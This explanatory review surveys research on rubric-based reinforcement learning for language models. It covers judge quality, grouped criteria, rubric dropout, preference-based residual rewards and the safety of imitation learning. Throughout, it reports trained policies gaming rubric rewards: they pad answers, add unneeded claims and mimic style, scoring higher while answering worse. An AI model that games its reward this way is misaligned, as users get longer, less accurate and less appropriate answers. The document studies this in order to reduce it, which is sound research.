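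The policy's score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, peaked at 0.293 with the weaker judge and then fell to 0.277. With the stronger judge it ended at 0.316. The decline did not show in the weaker judge's own scores, which rose almost to the end.

A better judge is the obvious remedy, but it costs more. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop without one. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collect its answers, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without the rubric:

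gap = average of [log π(y | x, rubric) − log π(y | x)], per token.

The gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria unprompted. Once it stops shrinking, further training on that judge is probably doing harm. Within each run, this measure's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97.

The stronger judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics. After a model was trained with that judge on medical questions, the panel preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

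Criteria that rewarded including something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria about what to avoid, such as errors or invented details, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims also rose.

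Answers that met more of the criteria for inclusion tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of their claims that were false was about the same (a correlation of −0.01). The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this part of their evidence is correlational. They didn't train another model on better-balanced rubrics, which would have shown whether the imbalance caused the decline.

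When the panel judged without the rubric, it still followed written instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Some of the reversal therefore comes from replacing one set of written criteria with another. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench questions, compared with 1.02 on the researchers' own medical questions.

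### When cheap criteria make up for a missed one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. The rubric gives 2 points for saying when to seek urgent care and 1 point for each of five other things: asking the baby's age, explaining how to take a temperature, and advising on fluids, on clothing and on keeping a record. A long answer that covers everything except urgent care scores 5/7 = 0.71. A short answer that covers urgent care, age and temperature would help the parent more but scores 4/7 = 0.57.

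The remedy is to put related criteria into groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them:

reward = Σ Wₖ · (product of the q's in group k) / Σ Wₖ.

Each q is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and Wₖ is the group's total weight. If urgent care, age and temperature form one group worth 4 points, and the other three criteria form a group worth 3, the long answer now scores 3/7 = 0.43 and the short one still scores 0.57.

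This also changes how much reward the policy gains from learning each part. Suppose it already asks the age in 90% of its answers and, independently, explains the temperature in 90%. Going from never giving the urgent advice to always giving it would raise the expected reward by 2/7 ≈ 0.29 under the weighted sum, and by 4/7 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.46 under the grouped version. The full method, ProRubric, also adds a failure clause to each group. For example, an answer might lose all credit for the urgent-care group if it buries the advice under other material.

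The study trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions and measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage is the HealthBench score under criteria written for each question. Appropriateness is the score under separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the user. A language model scored the answers against both sets of criteria.

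| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The model trained on the weighted sum answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. Asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric. The benefit therefore seems to come from not adding up separate scores for each criterion, and strict grouping is only one way to avoid that.

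The researchers also found the bad incentive before any training, by editing the untrained model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Naming another checklist item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Under ProRubric, the first edit raised the reward by 2.2 points and the second lowered it by 2.2. A developer could run the same check on a new rubric for very little money.

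No version of the reward brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. ProRubric still adds up the groups, so padding can still raise the reward, and answers averaged 9,800 characters after training with it, compared with 3,000 before. The untrained model's high score also somewhat overstates how good its answers were, since they were cautious and left out most of what the questions required. The effect also varies by task. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

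### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can exploit a rubric more easily if the same criteria apply at every training step. If "well organised" appears in thousands of rubrics, a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary earns that credit each time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out a random share of the criteria at each step. It scores all attempts at a question against the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

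One study trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the answers every 20 steps. Without dropout, Claude's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on difficult medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak, and by then every answer ran to the length limit.

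Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropout rates between 30% and 50% worked best, and at 60% the medical score was slightly lower than without dropout. The peak scores hardly changed, so dropout mainly slows the decline that follows. A developer who could recognise the peak and stop training there would gain little from dropout.

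Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current attempts. It did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, at 27.0% in medicine. They suggest that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria the policy is already learning to exploit.

Random dropout works less well when several criteria in a rubric reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together fixes this and improved the results further in both subjects.

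### Using preferences to fill gaps

Neither grouping nor dropout can reward a quality that the rubric never mentions. Spangher and colleagues found that even choosing among finished texts by written criteria can lose unstated preferences, and RL optimises for such criteria much harder. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) uses a reward model trained on comparisons to recover some of what the rubric leaves out.

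One study sorts its rubric criteria into broad dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. In chat, the total rubric score kept rising while conciseness scores fell. The study's first remedy compares attempts within each dimension separately and gives every dimension equal weight, so that a few criteria about style count as much as many about instructions. This raised the average late-training score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 67.4 to 72.5.

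They then add the reward model's score, but only the part that the rubric can't predict. With a single dimension, and with both scores put on a standard scale, the extra reward is

(p − ρr) / √(1 − ρ²),

where p is the preference score, r the rubric score and ρ the correlation between them. Suppose ρ is 0.6. An answer that scores 1 on both gets (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5, because the rubric already explains much of its appeal. An answer with the same preference score but a rubric score of −1 gets (1 + 0.6)/0.8 = 2.

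On the same benchmark, training on the rubric alone scored 67.41, on preferences alone 77.08, and on a simple sum of the two 78.12. Adding only the leftover part of the preference score gave 79.58. Most of the improvement over the rubric alone therefore came from using preferences, and the rubric added at most 2.5 points. The benchmark measures which chat answers win comparisons, which is close to what the reward model learned to predict. Xia and colleagues didn't test the method in medicine or science because no suitable reward models were available. The method also brings back the reward model's weaknesses, including any tendency to score apologies highly.

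### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Most rubrics separate bad answers from acceptable ones more easily than good answers from excellent ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters in RL. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β). Suppose the rewards of the starting model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. After training, 63% of answers come from the top tenth by reward and fewer than 1% from the bottom half. Mistakes in scoring the best answers therefore affect what the model learns far more than mistakes in scoring the worst. In their calculations, a reward that ranked only the top tenth correctly soon came close to the best possible result.

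To help rubrics separate strong answers, they have GPT-4.1 write a first version from the question alone, then show it two strong answers, ask what distinguishes them, and have it add the difference as a criterion. For a patient with serious symptoms, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added that the response should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The process can repeat with the two answers that score highest under the new rubric.

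The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred answers from the trained 8-billion-parameter model to answers from a stronger model of the same size. The last column shows how often each rubric ranked two strong answers in the same order as GPT-4.1, with ties counted as errors.

| Training signal | Wins, health | Wins, finance | Accuracy on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.8% | 26.0% | none |
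| Rubric from the question alone | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined with one excellent pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined with four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Refined with four varied, excellent pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

In the health domain, training a model to copy a strong model's answers worked better than training it on unrefined rubrics. Rubrics overtook copying only after another model had refined them by comparing excellent answers, so they were in a sense built from demonstrations. Models trained on the unrefined rubrics also peaked early and then declined, while refining the rubrics with varied pairs of answers delayed the decline until late in training.

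GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this design so that different preferences between writer and judge wouldn't affect the comparison, but the win rates therefore don't show whether doctors or bankers would agree with GPT-4.1's judgments. The health models' scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, did rise from 0.300 with the unrefined rubric to 0.351.

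### Copying the manner without the substance

Tone and layout are easier to copy than facts, because they recur in almost every example. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined models trained to copy ChatGPT's answers. Paid raters liked the models' fluent, confident and well-structured writing, but the models did no better on standard tests than before the training. With more examples, their style moved closer to ChatGPT's, while their performance on a set of factual questions stayed the same or got worse.

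The training loss also explains why such a model asserts things it doesn't know. Suppose a doctor's example answers always name a dose, and the model can't tell which of four doses is right for a new patient. The loss is lowest if the model gives each dose a 25% probability and "I'm not sure" zero, since the doctor never wrote that. The model will then name a dose with complete confidence and be wrong three times out of four. Adding examples in which the doctor admits ignorance won't fix this, because the doctor and the model are ignorant of different things.

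A model can become less truthful as it gets better at copying its training text. *TruthfulQA* (2021) coined the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers, such as common misconceptions, that a model gives because they are likely in that text.

The medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests the problem persists in newer models. Supervised fine-tuning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3, far above anything RL achieved, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. At 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning raised the score on a rubric-graded science benchmark by 11.5 points but cut accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 42.9% to 31.0%. RL with a weighted sum raised GPQA accuracy to 49.8%. The experiment doesn't show why fine-tuning lowered accuracy. The model may have learned to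 answer like an expert but become worse at working out the answer, or the new training may have overwritten some of its knowledge.

Self-distillation avoided such a loss of accuracy in Shenfeld and colleagues' medical test. A scoring step can also teach a model when not to answer. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I'm not sure" 0, the model scores best by answering only when it is more than 50% sure.

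### Whether copying is safer

Copying is arguably safer because imitation training penalises a model for exaggerating the teacher's habits. Suppose a teacher praises the pupil in 80% of her replies. A model trained to copy her has the lowest loss, about 0.50 per reply, when it also praises in 80% of replies. If it praises in 99%, the loss rises to 0.93. A reward for praise, by contrast, keeps rising until every reply contains some. Imitation training is still optimisation, but it gives the model no incentive to find extreme behaviour.

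*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) turns this into a guarantee for situations where a mistake can't be undone. Its imitator keeps several theories of how the demonstrator behaves, deliberately underestimates the probability of each action, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator what to do. Suppose that under one plausible theory a teacher asks a question 80% of the time and gives a hint 20% of the time, while under another the split is 60% and 40%. The imitator takes the lower figure for each action, so it asks a question 60% of the time, gives a hint 20% of the time, and consults the teacher the remaining 20% of the time.

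If any plausible theory of the demonstrator's behaviour predicts that she would never take an action, the imitator won't take it without consulting her. It needs to consult her less and less as it learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event, such as a disaster, would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it also stays unlikely with the imitator in charge.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such guarantee. The model does not query the teacher during training, and its errors can compound until it reaches conversations that no teacher would have got into. Methods that turn imitation back into a reward, such as RARO with its critic, also give the model a reward to exploit again. Even a model that copies a person perfectly is only as safe as that person.

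The larger objection is that a safe copy may not be useful enough, since pure imitation seldom surpasses the person it copies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises this objection but accepts that imitating safe people has many safety benefits. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) adds that imitators usually beat people only by doing the same things faster and more consistently, and so predicts that imitation will lose out to other methods in the long run. Imitators might still be useful as research assistants, helping people find ways to make stronger systems safe.

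*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proposes a compromise, an agent that pursues a reward but assumes the worst about whatever it doesn't understand. Like the cautious imitator, it consults a human mentor less often over time and eventually does at least about as well as the mentor. Unlike an imitator, it could do much better than the mentor, but the paper proves this only for a toy case.
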